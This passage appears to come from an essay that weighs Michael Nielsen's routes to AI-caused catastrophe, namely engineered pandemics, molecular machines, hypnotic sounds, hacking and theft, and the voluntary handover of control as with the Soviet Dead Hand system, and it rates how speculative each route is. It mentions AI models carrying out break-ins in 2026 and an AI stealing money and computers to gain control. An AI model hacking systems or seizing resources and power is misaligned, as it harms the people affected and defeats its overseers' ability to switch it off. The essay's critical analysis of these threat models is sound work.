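Nielsen's argument holds even if the AI isn't hostile. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an obedient superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, made and released nerve gas in the 1990s, killing and injuring people while its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse.

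But nobody has built Nielsen's virus or his other example, mirror-image bacteria, so he has replaced one speculative technology with others. The virus is less remote than the nanomachines, because each property he lists exists in some natural virus. He admits it is uncertain whether one virus could have them all. Such a virus would also have to reach nearly everyone on Earth to cause extinction. Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely enough to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions, and his argument is much stronger for those.

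The routes therefore depend on speculative technology to very different degrees, even if one assumes that superintelligence exists:

| Route | What nobody has built | Nearest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotic sounds | A sound that controls people | Human con artists |
| Molecular machines | A general-purpose assembler | Living cells |
| Engineered pandemic | One virus with all the worst properties | Viruses with one or some of them |
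| Hacking, bribery and impersonation | No new kind of machine needed | Ordinary crime, and the break-ins by AI models in 2026 |

Stealing money and computers is the route hardest to compare to a warp drive, but it is also the furthest from causing extinction. The theft wouldn't by itself kill anyone or give an AI permanent control, since people could fight back or switch off the networks it used.

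People might also hand over control voluntarily. Nielsen points out that the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were killed. This shows that a government can be willing to trust a machine with the power to kill millions, and that a machine can be given that power without a molecular factory. Dead Hand was much simpler than an AI and did what its makers wanted, so it doesn't show that an AI would use such power against its makers.
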